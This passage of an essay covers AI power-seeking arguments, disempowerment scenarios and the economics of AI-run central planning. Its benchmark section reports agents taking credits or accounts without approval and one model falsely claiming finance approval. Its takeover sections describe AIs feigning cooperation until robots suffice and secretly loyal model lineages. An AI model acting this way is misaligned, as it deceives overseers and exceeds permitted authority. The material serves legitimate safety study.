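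Real choices are rarely so clear, since most actions close off some possibilities and open others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. For example, an agent could have either of two kinds of power over four possible outcomes. A veto lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. A boost lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

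An agent that is easy to please, valuing three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0, gets an expected value of 1 from a veto and only 5/6 from a boost. An agent that is hard to please, valuing one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, gets 1/3 from a veto and 1/2 from a boost. People can't tell which kind of power an AI would want unless they know something about its goals.

Tarsney makes an exception for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such an agent has both the veto and the boost, so the difficulty of comparing them disappears. It would still have a reason to hold back if the attempt required large sacrifices or it already expected to do well. But in a world where many agents check one another, the argument predicts much less. A powerful AI is therefore more likely to try to take control of production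 if control is already within its reach.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that an AI could value resources, and sometimes pursue them, without going so far as to permanently disempower humanity. Similarly, most people would like more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if they were sure of getting away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Thorstad argues that fears of catastrophe depend on the much stronger claim that an AI would permanently disempower humanity to get resources, which neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish.

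Thorstad also objects to counting states. If designers replaced an agent's single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which it could only count sheep, the reasoning of Turner and colleagues would imply that most goals favour going there. The two-button example has the same problem. If the left button led to a choice of five end states that differed only in trivial ways, it would be best five times in eight. A sensible agent would presumably treat the five as one, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

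The strongest objection seems to be that an AI's goals aren't chosen at random. Suppose a man could help an old lady across the road, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most rearrangements of his values would favour one of the crimes, but this doesn't make him likely to commit one, because he didn't get his values at random. Developers train an AI on particular tasks and reward some kinds of behaviour over others. That process can go wrong, but its errors needn't resemble a random rearrangement of rewards.

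These criticisms don't refute a narrower claim. An agent probably has a reason to take extra resources if they would let it do more, and if taking them would require little sacrifice and wouldn't conflict with anything else it values. Whether a particular AI is in that position depends on its training and circumstances, so theorems about random goals can't establish it.

Thorstad is fairly optimistic about language models, partly because they seem to understand what people mean. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model that can explain why something is wrong may still do it, so researchers have to test how AI agents act by giving them tools, a task and a rule that gets in the way.

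### What agents do when a rule gets in the way

Such tests are easy to get wrong. If a prompt practically tells a model to acquire resources, the test shows that the model can do so, not that it would choose to. Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test, or may misunderstand their instructions. In earlier experiments, models often sabotaged attempts to shut them down, but a follow-up analysis found that ambiguous instructions explained much of this behaviour.

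*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tried to avoid these problems by giving AI agents ordinary office work. Each of seven tasks had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. The prompt described the work but didn't suggest the shortcut, which the agents could discover from the available files and tools. The researchers ran each task three times for every combination of ten models and eight conditions, making 1,680 runs. They scored most runs automatically, by checking what the agent had changed rather than how it explained itself.

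In two of the tasks, the agent can take resources directly. In one, a team is about to run out of credits for its online services, and the agent can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In the other, the agent has to submit a computing job before a deadline and can use a more privileged account that nobody assigned to it. The other tasks include shortcuts such as overriding a maintenance pause or interfering with a scheduled shutdown.

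Agents took a shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. The published totals and differences between conditions imply the following counts, each out of 210 runs:

| Condition | Runs with a shortcut |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| Rule left vague | 14 |
| Forbidden, with critical stakes | 4 |
| Forbidden, with critical stakes in existential terms | 3 |
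| Permitted and useful | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | 1 |
| Forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The overall rate of 5.1 per cent includes 18 runs in which the rules allowed the shortcut. The rules clearly forbade it in 1,050 runs, and agents took it in 54 of these, which is also 5.1 per cent. Of those 54 runs, 37 came from the condition in which the official route was blocked. When the official route was open, agents broke a clear rule in only 2 per cent of runs.

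Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, but raising the stakes had almost no effect. Agents also used a permitted shortcut much more often when it helped with the task than when it didn't. This is the best evidence in the study that agents acted as they did partly because it was useful. It fits the step in Bostrom's argument from noticing that something would help to pursuing it, at least on a small scale.

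The models differed greatly in how often they took shortcuts. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each did so in about a sixth of their runs and together accounted for 57 of the 86 cases (66.3 per cent), while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. Such large differences fit better with Thorstad's view that training matters than with the view that almost any goal would lead an agent to break rules for resources, regardless of training.

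### Five hundred credits

Three of the seven tasks, including the one about another team's budget, produced 73 of the 86 shortcuts. The other four, including the one about the computing account, produced only 13, so agents used the unassigned account in at most 13 of its 240 runs. The agents evidently were not equally inclined to take every resource within reach.

In two runs of the budget task with the official route blocked, the agent cut its own team's services to the safe minimum and asked for more credits, but was still 500 short. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, took 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department could reconcile the accounts later. In another run, where the rule was vague, Gemini 3 Flash took credits without approval and then told the user that finance had approved the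 transfer.

A review of the 86 cases, carried out largely by other AI models, confirmed that in 83 of them the agent had taken a shortcut to complete its task. The other three looked like scoring errors. In 74 of the 83, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened a document setting out the relevant policy or limits. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no evidence of a coherent strategy against the users. The behaviour looks more like an effort to finish the task than an attempt to build up power.

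A small follow-up tested remedies on the two Gemini models, using the three tasks with the most shortcuts. With the official route blocked, the models took shortcuts in 13 of 18 runs. Three remedies each reduced this to 4 of 18: a general reminder to report obstacles instead of breaking the rules, a specific statement of the rule, and an approved way to record that the task couldn't be finished.

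Nine of the 12 remaining shortcuts were in the budget task. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro took the credits, then returned them because the rules banned transfers between teams. It then decided that the other team's account was an internal resource and took them again, and a rule about property is hard to enforce if the agent can make that decision itself.

### From short tasks to real power

The benchmark shows that some AI agents will break rules to take resources that would help them finish a job. It doesn't show whether they would gather resources for later use, which is the behaviour Bostrom predicts. An agent in the budget task had little reason to build a reserve, because its work ended once the team had enough credits. An AI that ran a power company for twenty years would have many more uses for a reserve.

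Short tasks also can't reproduce the case that most worries Tarsney, in which an agent could gain near-absolute power. The agents worked in small simulated offices, where the largest prize was a few hundred credits or an earlier place in a queue. A simulation could appear to offer control of a whole economy, but a capable model might well realise that the offer wasn't real. Even in these tasks, 11 transcripts contained clear signs that the model suspected a test, and it may have suspected one in others without mentioning it.

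A clean record in a small test is also weak evidence about rare behaviour. GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in 168 runs. If the runs were independent, that result is still reasonably consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.8 per cent. At that rate, an AI making 10,000 purchasing decisions a day would break the rules about 180 times a day. The true rate could also be zero, and 168 runs are too few to distinguish between the two.

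The tests also don't show what happens when people resist. Finance staff who discovered the missing credits could presumably cancel the transfer and change the permissions. An AI with real power might be able to prevent that. It would then have less to lose by taking resources, and the narrower version of the instrumental argument would apply more strongly. But such an AI would also see more serious consequences for other people, and a well-trained system might refuse to cause them even if it sometimes bent the rules over a few credits.

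The condition with the blocked route probably matters most for an AI that manages production. Such a system would constantly run into limits on fuel, land, computing power and money, because other people need those things too. Suppose it is told to keep fertiliser plants running through a cold January and runs short of gas. If it can redirect gas from nearby homes, it faces much the same choice as the agents in the budget task. Unlike the 500 credits in that task, which the finance department can return in February, a week of lost heating can't be given back to the households.

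## How control over production could end up in one place

Control over production is in one place when nobody outside can refuse to cooperate or get supplies elsewhere. An AI that diverts gas from homes to a fertiliser plant is a local problem as long as somebody else runs the pipeline and can close the valve. The problem is much larger if the same AI, or the same few people, also control the pipeline, the power stations and the police who would enforce a court order. Legal ownership alone doesn't give this kind of control, because a company that owned every farm in a country would still have to obey a parliament that could tax it or break it up.

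Whoever controls a superintelligence might take over even if the AI itself never would. This is partly why *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) rejects the view, held by many people who expect superintelligence, that everything depends on whether developers align it. People could also lose control gradually without anyone seizing it, or give it up on purpose.

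### An AI seizes control

An AI takeover would start with a system that could use extra resources to further its goals and had a realistic chance of getting them. Tarsney's argument suggests that this chance matters a great deal, because an agent has the most reason to seize control when control is already within reach.

A single AI project could gain control over production through the number and speed of the AI systems it runs. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) puts the computing power of the largest AI company in 2030 at about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI matched the brain's efficiency, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies, each about as capable as a person. A copy that thought ten times as fast as a person and never rested would do a month's thinking in a day. Such systems could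 also design their own successors, which might put one project far ahead of the others.

However capable an AI is, its data centres need electricity, cooling and replacement chips, and people still have to supply them. An AI that overthrew those people before robots could do their jobs would soon stop working. A capable system with bad goals would therefore have a reason to cooperate until machines ran the power stations and chip factories. Its good behaviour until then would be weak evidence of what it would do afterwards.

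In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is optimistic that a mixture of measures can prevent this, including better training, research into what happens inside a model, public disclosure of worrying behaviour, and laws that bind every developer. He worries most about the laws and about the least responsible companies, which oppose regulation most strongly. That worry seems right, since careful training at four companies does little about a fifth that is careless and ahead. Having several developers at a similar level would be safer than having one, because if one system went rogue, the others could resist it, unless they all shared the same flaw.

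### A few people stop needing everyone else

An AI that always obeyed its operators would remove the danger of an AI takeover but make a takeover by humans easier. Sharma, Kumar and Jakhar (2024) argue in *The End of History?* that a society that had solved alignment would still face the problem of who controls the AI, and that the answer would determine whether the society could share out material goods fairly.

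Today even a dictator depends on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, officials can leak or resign, and workers can strike. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could end this dependence by letting a leader replace all of these people with machines loyal to one person. After a coup, the leader could even replace the allies who helped carry it out.

Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible coups begin with someone who wants a more moderate amount of power and isn't yet planning a coup. In one of their scenarios, a country under threat from a rival hurries to buy robot soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, wants the robots to obey presidential orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the president, but nobody specifies which takes priority, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order.

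Rivalry between armies drives this process, as does leaders' ordinary wish for obedient staff. Deciding which orders an AI should refuse is also technically difficult. Presidents and chief executives have legitimate authority, so an AI that refused all their doubtful orders would be useless. In a constitutional crisis, even judges may disagree about which orders are legal.

AI systems could also be loyal to someone in secret. A chief executive whose company had replaced its engineers with AI could tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. Each generation would pass that loyalty on to the next, eventually including systems that ran an army's drones. When Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025, researchers could already train models to deceive users, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. The danger depends on whether methods for hiding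 loyalties improve faster than methods for detecting them. An auditor with weaker AI than the company it was auditing would be at a disadvantage.

The proposed safeguards are meant to restore the need for other people's consent. Developers would build rules against helping with coups into their models, let outsiders audit the models, and protect them even from the company's own executives. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person command enough of it to stage a coup. Amodei similarly fears too few "fingers on the button", and lists AI companies, by implication including Anthropic, among the possible culprits.

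Davidson and colleagues accept that a leader on the way to seizing power could remove safeguards, but argue that no leader could remove all of them alone, and that some would be tempted only if they saw a clear opportunity. The argument is persuasive where courts and legislatures still work, but it offers little to people who already live under a dictator.

The blogger Scott Alexander is more hopeful in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. Governments could insist that AI obey them and not the companies, or several AI powers could be strong enough to block one another. Alexander thinks it quite likely that democracy would then survive and voters could tax the owners of the machines. But these arrangements would protect people better against companies than against governments. If obeying "the government" comes to mean obeying the president, the problem of the robot soldiers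 returns. And as Amodei points out, several rival powers could hold each other in check while each repressed its own population.

A human coup could also turn into an AI takeover. A comment in the Alignment Forum's discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who seize power against the wishes of nearly everyone can't recruit many humans to monitor their AI, so they have to trust it. If the AI has goals of its own, they will have removed the main obstacle to its taking over.

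### Competition removes people one decision at a time

People could also lose control without a coup or a rogue AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that firms and governments continuing to make sensible choices under competition would be enough to cause this.

Suppose a supermarket chain makes 3p of profit on every pound of sales and spends 2p having staff review the orders that an AI places with suppliers. The AI is usually right, so a rival drops the review and cuts its prices by 1p in the pound. The first chain can do the same or lose customers. Ten years later, the suppliers' sales departments are AI systems too, and nobody at either chain has ever placed an order for eight hundred shops. Although the directors still have the legal right to take ordering back from the AI, they no longer employ anyone who could do it.

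The same pressure would act on the economy as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues point out that wages and other payments for labour make up about 60 per cent of US output, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. Companies serve ordinary people largely because those people have money, and most of them have money because companies need their work. If AI did the work, less money would reach households unless governments redistributed it. More of what companies made would go to other AI-run businesses. AI might also concentrate control by bringing into one office the local knowledge that once kept decisions dispersed, an effect that the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig have modelled.

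Governments also compete with each other, and a state that kept human officers and officials might fall behind one that replaced them with AI. As AI took over more work, governments would rely less on their citizens for taxes and soldiers, a need that has historically given them reasons to listen to the public. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to draft, explain and carry out laws.

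Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. These stay scarce after machines have made most other goods cheap, so a household could own plenty of furniture but be unable to afford a place to live.

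Governments could slow the process by requiring human approval for important decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, and taxing the revenue they generate. Each measure would reduce profits, so companies would have a reason to evade it, and a country that acted alone might fall behind others. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. Redistribution has a further drawback. If most people lived on state payments, they would have less influence over the government, which would have more power over them.

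Rules that bind everyone may work better than this argument implies. Every airline has to fly large passenger jets with two pilots, so none loses business by doing it. The supermarkets could likewise keep their human buyers if a rule required all of them to. Agreement is much harder between armies, because a country can't easily check what software its rival's missiles are running.

Another objection, raised in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress continues without interruption while society is in upheaval. AI companies need investors, reliable electricity and a working chip industry, and mass unemployment or unrest could disrupt all three. That might delay the loss of control or stop it halfway. But neither would help the supermarkets much, because the systems they had already installed would be good enough to keep their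 former buyers out of work.

### Would rulers still provide for people?

Whether control ended up with a few people or with institutions that no longer depended on anyone's work, the rest of the population would need a reason other than their work to expect a share of what was produced. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, fear they wouldn't have one. States and companies now invest in people partly because people make them money. A government that builds schools gets more productive taxpayers, and a company that pays well keeps its engineers. If AI brought in the revenue, these investments would no longer be profitable, and powerful organisations would tend to stop making them.

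The name "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their citizens badly. A government that can sell oil has less reason to educate its workforce. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, because oil still takes workers to extract and will eventually run out. One warning sign would be a rise in the share of public revenue that comes from companies. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of public revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, whereas Saudi Arabia gets about three-quarters of its revenue from oil.

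The oil states don't all behave alike, though. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, both poor autocracies around 1970. From 1995 to 2014 each earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers spend on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would protect anyone from a ruler with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones.

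Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, think such worries may be too fatalistic. Practically every rich country already makes large payments to people whose labour has little market value, including the old, the disabled and the destitute. Trammell and Ho see no law of nature against continuing such payments indefinitely. The payments continue because taxpayers in effect police one another. A rich person who cheats faces a legal system that all the others fund, and they fund it because they would be punished too if they didn't.

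Part of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because pensioners vote and the workers who pay for pensions expect to draw one. Today's recipients also live among a majority whose work the government still needs. Their treatment shows that people with bargaining power will support a minority without it, but not what would happen if almost everyone lost that power at once. Severely disabled people are a better example for Trammell and Ho's argument, because they can't strike and are too few to win elections, yet many countries have supported them for generations. Habit, law and sympathy are evidently part of the reason.

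Abundance would also make it easier to be generous. Energy use could grow about sixtyfold before reaching the heat limit, so a ruler who felt only slightly obliged to people could still keep everyone warm. But the same ruler could cut people off just as easily, and a small share is secure only if nobody powerful wants it for something else.

Established benefits can also shrink for people with the least influence. *When rentier patronage breaks down* describes how Gulf monarchies have shared oil wealth mainly through government jobs, which are becoming unavailable to many young citizens as budgets tighten and populations grow.

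Drago and Laine seem right that rulers would lose one important reason to provide for people, and Trammell and Ho seem right that it isn't the only reason. Norway is the most encouraging example. It was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and it built a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Norwegians could make their government share the money because they already had working elections and courts. A coup would end that power and gradual delegation would weaken it, so the reply to the intelligence curse is strongest where neither has happened. Trammell and Ho concede that people might want a firmer guarantee than continued cooperation among the wealthy, such as capital of their own.

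### Handing over control on purpose

People might also give an AI control of distribution because they expect it to do the job better. Amodei described a version of this in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expects AI to eventually become so cheap and capable that the present economic system stops making sense. One replacement he imagines is a capitalist economy of AI systems that give large amounts of resources to humans. The AI systems would decide what "makes sense to reward in humans", based on judgement ultimately derived from human values.

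This would be rationing, with each person's share set by assessment, though the shares might be enormous. The word "reward" implies that some people would get more than others for reasons the AI systems had chosen. Amodei doesn't specify whose values would count or whether anyone could appeal. The idea is only a few lines of speculation in his essay, listed beside a universal basic income and the possibility that human work keeps its value. He adds that every option has many possible problems and warns that some directions could be exploitative.

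Those lines became part of a public dispute two years later. On 25 November 2026 the news site Axios published *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026). According to Mills's sources, some Anthropic employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also collected past remarks by Amodei. In one, from February, he talked about wanting to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. In another, he said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Anthropic replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

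Mills contrasted these views with those of rival executives, who had not named Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference that month.

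Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that legitimate democratic processes must govern AI, and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination. Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), reports that Amodei opposes letting AI govern but often favours letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a drug. Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him.

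Mills's opening summary describes Amodei as saying that AI *should* potentially distribute resources, though Amodei's 2024 essay said only that it *could*. Mills does later call the scenario "one possible future". But The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's answer didn't address his earlier remarks. Lovely (2026) objects in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that nobody voted for the attempt to replace people with machines.

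Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task works well for cars but badly for distribution. An AI might work out how much heating each household needs in January better than any office could, but in completing that task it would also decide who is cold. A parliament could set the general rule and leave the AI to apply it, but whoever applies a rule about need has to make thousands of judgements that the rule doesn't settle.

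A good record at forecasting demand for fuel would be a reason to trust an AI's forecasts, but not its view of who deserves the fuel. Supporters of handing control to an AI compare it to self-driving cars, which they say people should accept once the cars are shown to be safer than human drivers. That argument works for cars because everyone agrees that fewer road deaths are better, but people disagree about what counts as a fair share.

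Democratic control would also require the practical ability to change course. Voters could put an AI in charge of the power grid for five years and keep the right to dismiss it. But if the grid's engineers had all retired by the end of that term and no other system could do the job, voters would have to reappoint the AI whatever they thought of its decisions.

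## Whether an AI planner could run an economy

An AI that gained control of production might still run it badly. It could build steelworks where people needed hospitals, or fill warehouses with shoes in the wrong sizes. Since 1920, economists have argued about whether any central planner that directly sets production and distribution could match a market, a dispute known as the socialist calculation debate. The people who started it assumed that human clerks would do the planning, so an AI planner might avoid some of their objections, but only those that relied on that assumption.

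### Mises, Lange and Hayek

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the debate with a problem about capital goods, the machines and materials that producers use to make other things. Suppose a factory can make a boiler from 10 kilograms of copper, or from 15 kilograms of aluminium and an extra hour on a lathe. In a market economy, the manager looks up the prices of copper, aluminium and lathe time and picks the cheaper method. Those prices reflect what other producers would pay, so the cheaper method is roughly the one that takes less away from everyone else. Mises argued that if the state owned all capital goods, nobody would trade them and they would have no genuine prices, so a planner could count the kilograms and hours each method used but couldn't add them up to compare the total costs.

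The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in 1936 that a planning board could set the prices itself and correct them by trial and error. Factory managers would treat the board's prices as given. The board would raise the price of any good that ran short and lower the price of any that piled up.

Suppose that at a price of p, factories want 100 − 5p tonnes of copper and mines offer 5p. If the board starts at a price of 8, factories want 60 tonnes and mines offer 40. If it then raises the price by 1 for every 20 tonnes of shortage, the price goes to 9, then 9.5, then 9.75, and approaches 10, where the two amounts match. The board can adjust prices this way without knowing why anyone wants copper.

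The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek objected in 1945 that planning schemes start from facts that no single mind can have. A planning office can look up general rules in a textbook, but much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a haulier may know that a lorry is coming home half empty on Tuesday, but the trip will be over by the time a form about it reaches the capital.

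Prices let people act on such knowledge without passing it on. Hayek's example, which Daron Acemoglu retells in a 2023 Project Syndicate column, is tin. When tin becomes scarcer, its price rises and its users economise, without needing to know whether a mine has flooded or somebody has found a new use for the metal. Lange's board would also publish a price for tin, but it would need one for every grade in every town, and it would have to revise them all as quickly as traders do.

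A planner therefore has to compute a plan, learn what people know and want, and get them to report it truthfully. Lange later treated the computing as the main difficulty, describing the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" that a computer could replace. The Cosmos Institute essay *AI won't fix central planning* calls this a misreading of Hayek, who was more concerned with where the knowledge comes from than with how fast anyone can process it.

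### A plan for two industries

The standard planning calculation comes from the economist Wassily Leontief. It starts with what households want and works out how much every industry has to produce, including what the industries use up themselves.

Take an economy that makes only electricity and steel, with these recipes:

| | To make one unit of electricity | To make one unit of steel |
|---|---|---|
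| Electricity used | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Steel used | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Households want 60 units of electricity and 30 of steel. If x₁ is the total output of electricity and x₂ the total output of steel, then

x₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 60

x₂ = 0.1x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 30.

Economists write this as x = Ax + d, where A is the table of recipes, d is what households want and x is total output. The steel equation gives x₂ = 0.125x₁ + 37.5. Putting that into the electricity equation gives 0.75x₁ = 75, so the economy has to make 100 units of electricity and 50 of steel. The industries use 40 units of the electricity and 20 of the steel, leaving exactly what households want.

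A planner can also reach the totals in rounds. Making 60 units of electricity and 30 of steel uses up 24 units of electricity and 12 of steel. Making those uses up another 9.6 and 4.8, and so on. Each round is 40 per cent of the one before, and the rounds add up to 100 and 50. If households then asked for 6 more units of steel, the plan would rise to 104 units of electricity and 58 of steel, so power stations as well as steelworks would have to produce more.

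This version allows only one recipe for each good, so a planner can't use it to choose between copper and aluminium for boilers. With linear programming, the planner can compare them by listing every recipe, the available amount of each resource and a goal, such as delivering as much heating as possible. The method then finds the best combination of activities, provided the goal and all the limits are straight-line relationships.

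The solution also yields "shadow prices", which the planner can use to compare recipes. If one more tonne of copper would let the plan deliver 40 more boilers, copper's shadow price is 40 boilers a tonne. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich worked out this method. It answers much of Mises's objection, because the planner gets usable prices without any trade, provided its recipes, limits and goal are right.

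### Computing the plan

The size of the calculation was once a serious worry. In 1962 the computer scientist Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to the Soviet authorities, who eventually refused to pay for it. An ordinary desktop computer can now do a calculation that no ministry of that time could have done. Samothrakis (2020), in *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*, used one to solve x = Ax + d for invented economies with up to 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods, each in less than twenty seconds.

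In November 2026 the theory of linear programming caught up with the practice. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reports that OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for it on 24 November. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls this one of the two big open problems in optimisation and explains that earlier methods ran only in weakly polynomial time. The work these methods do grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, but that size includes the length of the numbers in the data. The same plan could need more steps of arithmetic if its figures had twelve digits instead of three. With a strongly polynomial algorithm, the limit on the number of steps depends only on how many variables and constraints there are.

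That is a major result in mathematics, but it probably changes little for a planner. Commercial software already solves very large linear programmes, and few factory managers know their recipes to twelve digits. Real planning is also harder than linear programming, since demand is uncertain, factories take years to build and some costs don't rise in a straight line. Faster algorithms and better AI will help with all of these problems.

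However, no algorithm can check whether the numbers it receives are true. In Samothrakis's largest cases, each good needed 2,000 others as inputs, which required about 100 million figures for how much of each input went into each good. The computer generated these figures, but a real planner would have to collect them and update them as they changed.

### Learning what people know and want

Automation would remove part of this difficulty. Hayek's haulier knew about the half-empty lorry because a person had loaded it. If a robot loads the lorry, it records the empty space, and a planner that runs the robots gets the record immediately. The same is true of most recipes. When machines make the steel, the planner can measure how much electricity the steelworks uses without asking a manager.

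What households want is harder to measure, but a planner could pay people an income, let them spend it, as Lange's scheme allowed, and watch what sold. For basic goods, it might not even need to do this. Samothrakis supports planning but calls the knowledge objection "still very valid", and answers it only in part, by arguing that most people have similar priorities for food, shelter, electricity and health care, and that these change slowly enough to forecast. The proposal therefore covers only such goods and leaves anything people value for its scarcity to the market.

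Critics of planning reply that some knowledge never gets into the records. The Cosmos Institute's essay describes a bank manager who meets a business owner asking for more time to repay a loan, and senses that something is wrong. The manager couldn't list the cues, and choosing what to record about such meetings means deciding in advance what matters. Similar arguments have been wrong before, as the essay partly acknowledges. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who popularized the idea of unspoken knowledge, used driving as an example, and some cars now drive themselves. A system that learns from millions of loans might well do better than the bank manager without anyone knowing how.

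The essay's better argument is that some knowledge doesn't exist until somebody takes a risk. In 1979 Akio Morita, a co-founder of Sony, launched the Walkman over the objections of the rest of the company. Sony's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. More data of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because people came to want a Walkman partly by seeing one. *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* (Martinelli, 2024) similarly argues that no AI planner can replace the initiative of entrepreneurs.

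But a planner could run experiments too. It could make ten thousand Walkmans and see who bought them, and an AI could probably run far more trials than Sony did. The difficulty is that the planner would decide what to try. Morita needed to overrule only one company, and if Sony had refused, an inventor elsewhere could have taken a similar idea to a rival. In a fully planned economy, an inventor turned down by the planner would have nobody else to ask. The planner could set aside resources for people to spend on projects it thought foolish, but that would mean giving up some of its control over production.

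Zou takes a similar middle position in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, arguing that AI strengthens the case for planning in fields such as logistics but that Hayek's argument still holds. That seems right as long as people come up with many of the new ideas. If AI systems came up with nearly all of them, Hayek's argument would apply more to people's wants than to their inventions, and it would be much weaker.

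### Getting truthful reports

People who know something useful may have a reason to lie about it. A factory manager who expects next year's target to follow this year's output will hide spare capacity. A manager who competes with others for materials will ask for more than the factory needs. Under Samothrakis's plan, factories would report their recipes and citizens would report their wants every day. The plan assumes that everyone finds it worthwhile to cooperate.

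Economists have designed payments that make it in each participant's interest to report honestly. Under a Groves mechanism, each participant in effect pays for the loss its claim imposes on everyone else. Suppose a planner has one spare generator, worth 70 to a bakery and 50 to a laundry. If the planner simply believed their reports, both would exaggerate. Instead, it gives the generator to whoever reports the higher value and charges the winner what the other reported.

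Neither the bakery nor the laundry can gain by lying, whatever the other reports. If both tell the truth, the bakery wins the generator, pays 50 and gains 20. Reporting 200 would get it the same result. The laundry could win only by reporting more than 70, and would then pay 70 for something worth 50 to it.

But they can gain by lying together. If the laundry agrees to report nothing, the bakery gets the generator free and can pay the laundry 20, leaving both better off at the planner's expense. The mechanism also measures need in money. That is reasonable between a bakery and a laundry, but between households with very different incomes it brings back the problem in Weitzman's comparison, where richer people buy more than they need. The planner also has to keep its promise not to use the answers later, because otherwise a bakery that admits to a value of 70 this year may face a higher charge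 next year.

A planner could instead audit people's claims about what they need. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, reports a simulation of 1,500 participants with different needs. Liars exaggerated their needs by 15 to 140 per cent. The audit caught 91 per cent of them, and lying left people worse off on average. Fernández Salguero gives several reasons not to read much into this. Everyone lied at once, whereas the usual test is whether one person can gain by lying while the rest are honest. The auditor also had a fairly accurate estimate of each person's true need, which nobody in the simulation could tamper with, and a planner with estimates that good would have little reason to ask people what they need.

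Replacing the managers with AI wouldn't automatically end the lying. A single AI running every factory would have no managers to mislead it, but a planner might well use many AI systems, each with a factory to run and targets to meet. One agent in the office tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues falsely reported that it had approval to take credits, and an AI running a steelworks that was short of electricity could mislead a planner in the same way. The planner could at least check the steelworks' claims against logs and meters. A household's claim that it needs more heating would be harder to check, because the household may be the only witness to how cold it feels.

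### Headquarters and two managers

If AI makes knowledge easier to collect, control may become more centralised even if no planner wants it. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) models how this could happen inside a business. In the model, a headquarters works with two local managers, who might each run a café under the same brand. Each manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. No contract can specify that effort, so managers make it only if they receive some of the extra income. Ownership of the cafés determines what each party could earn without the others, and therefore how they divide the income.

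Two numbers describe the business:

- The coordination multiplier, λ, is how many times more a manager's extra effort yields when two cafés operate together under headquarters than when there is only one. It is at least 1.
- Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of the one-café yield that the manager could get without headquarters. It lies between 0 and 1.

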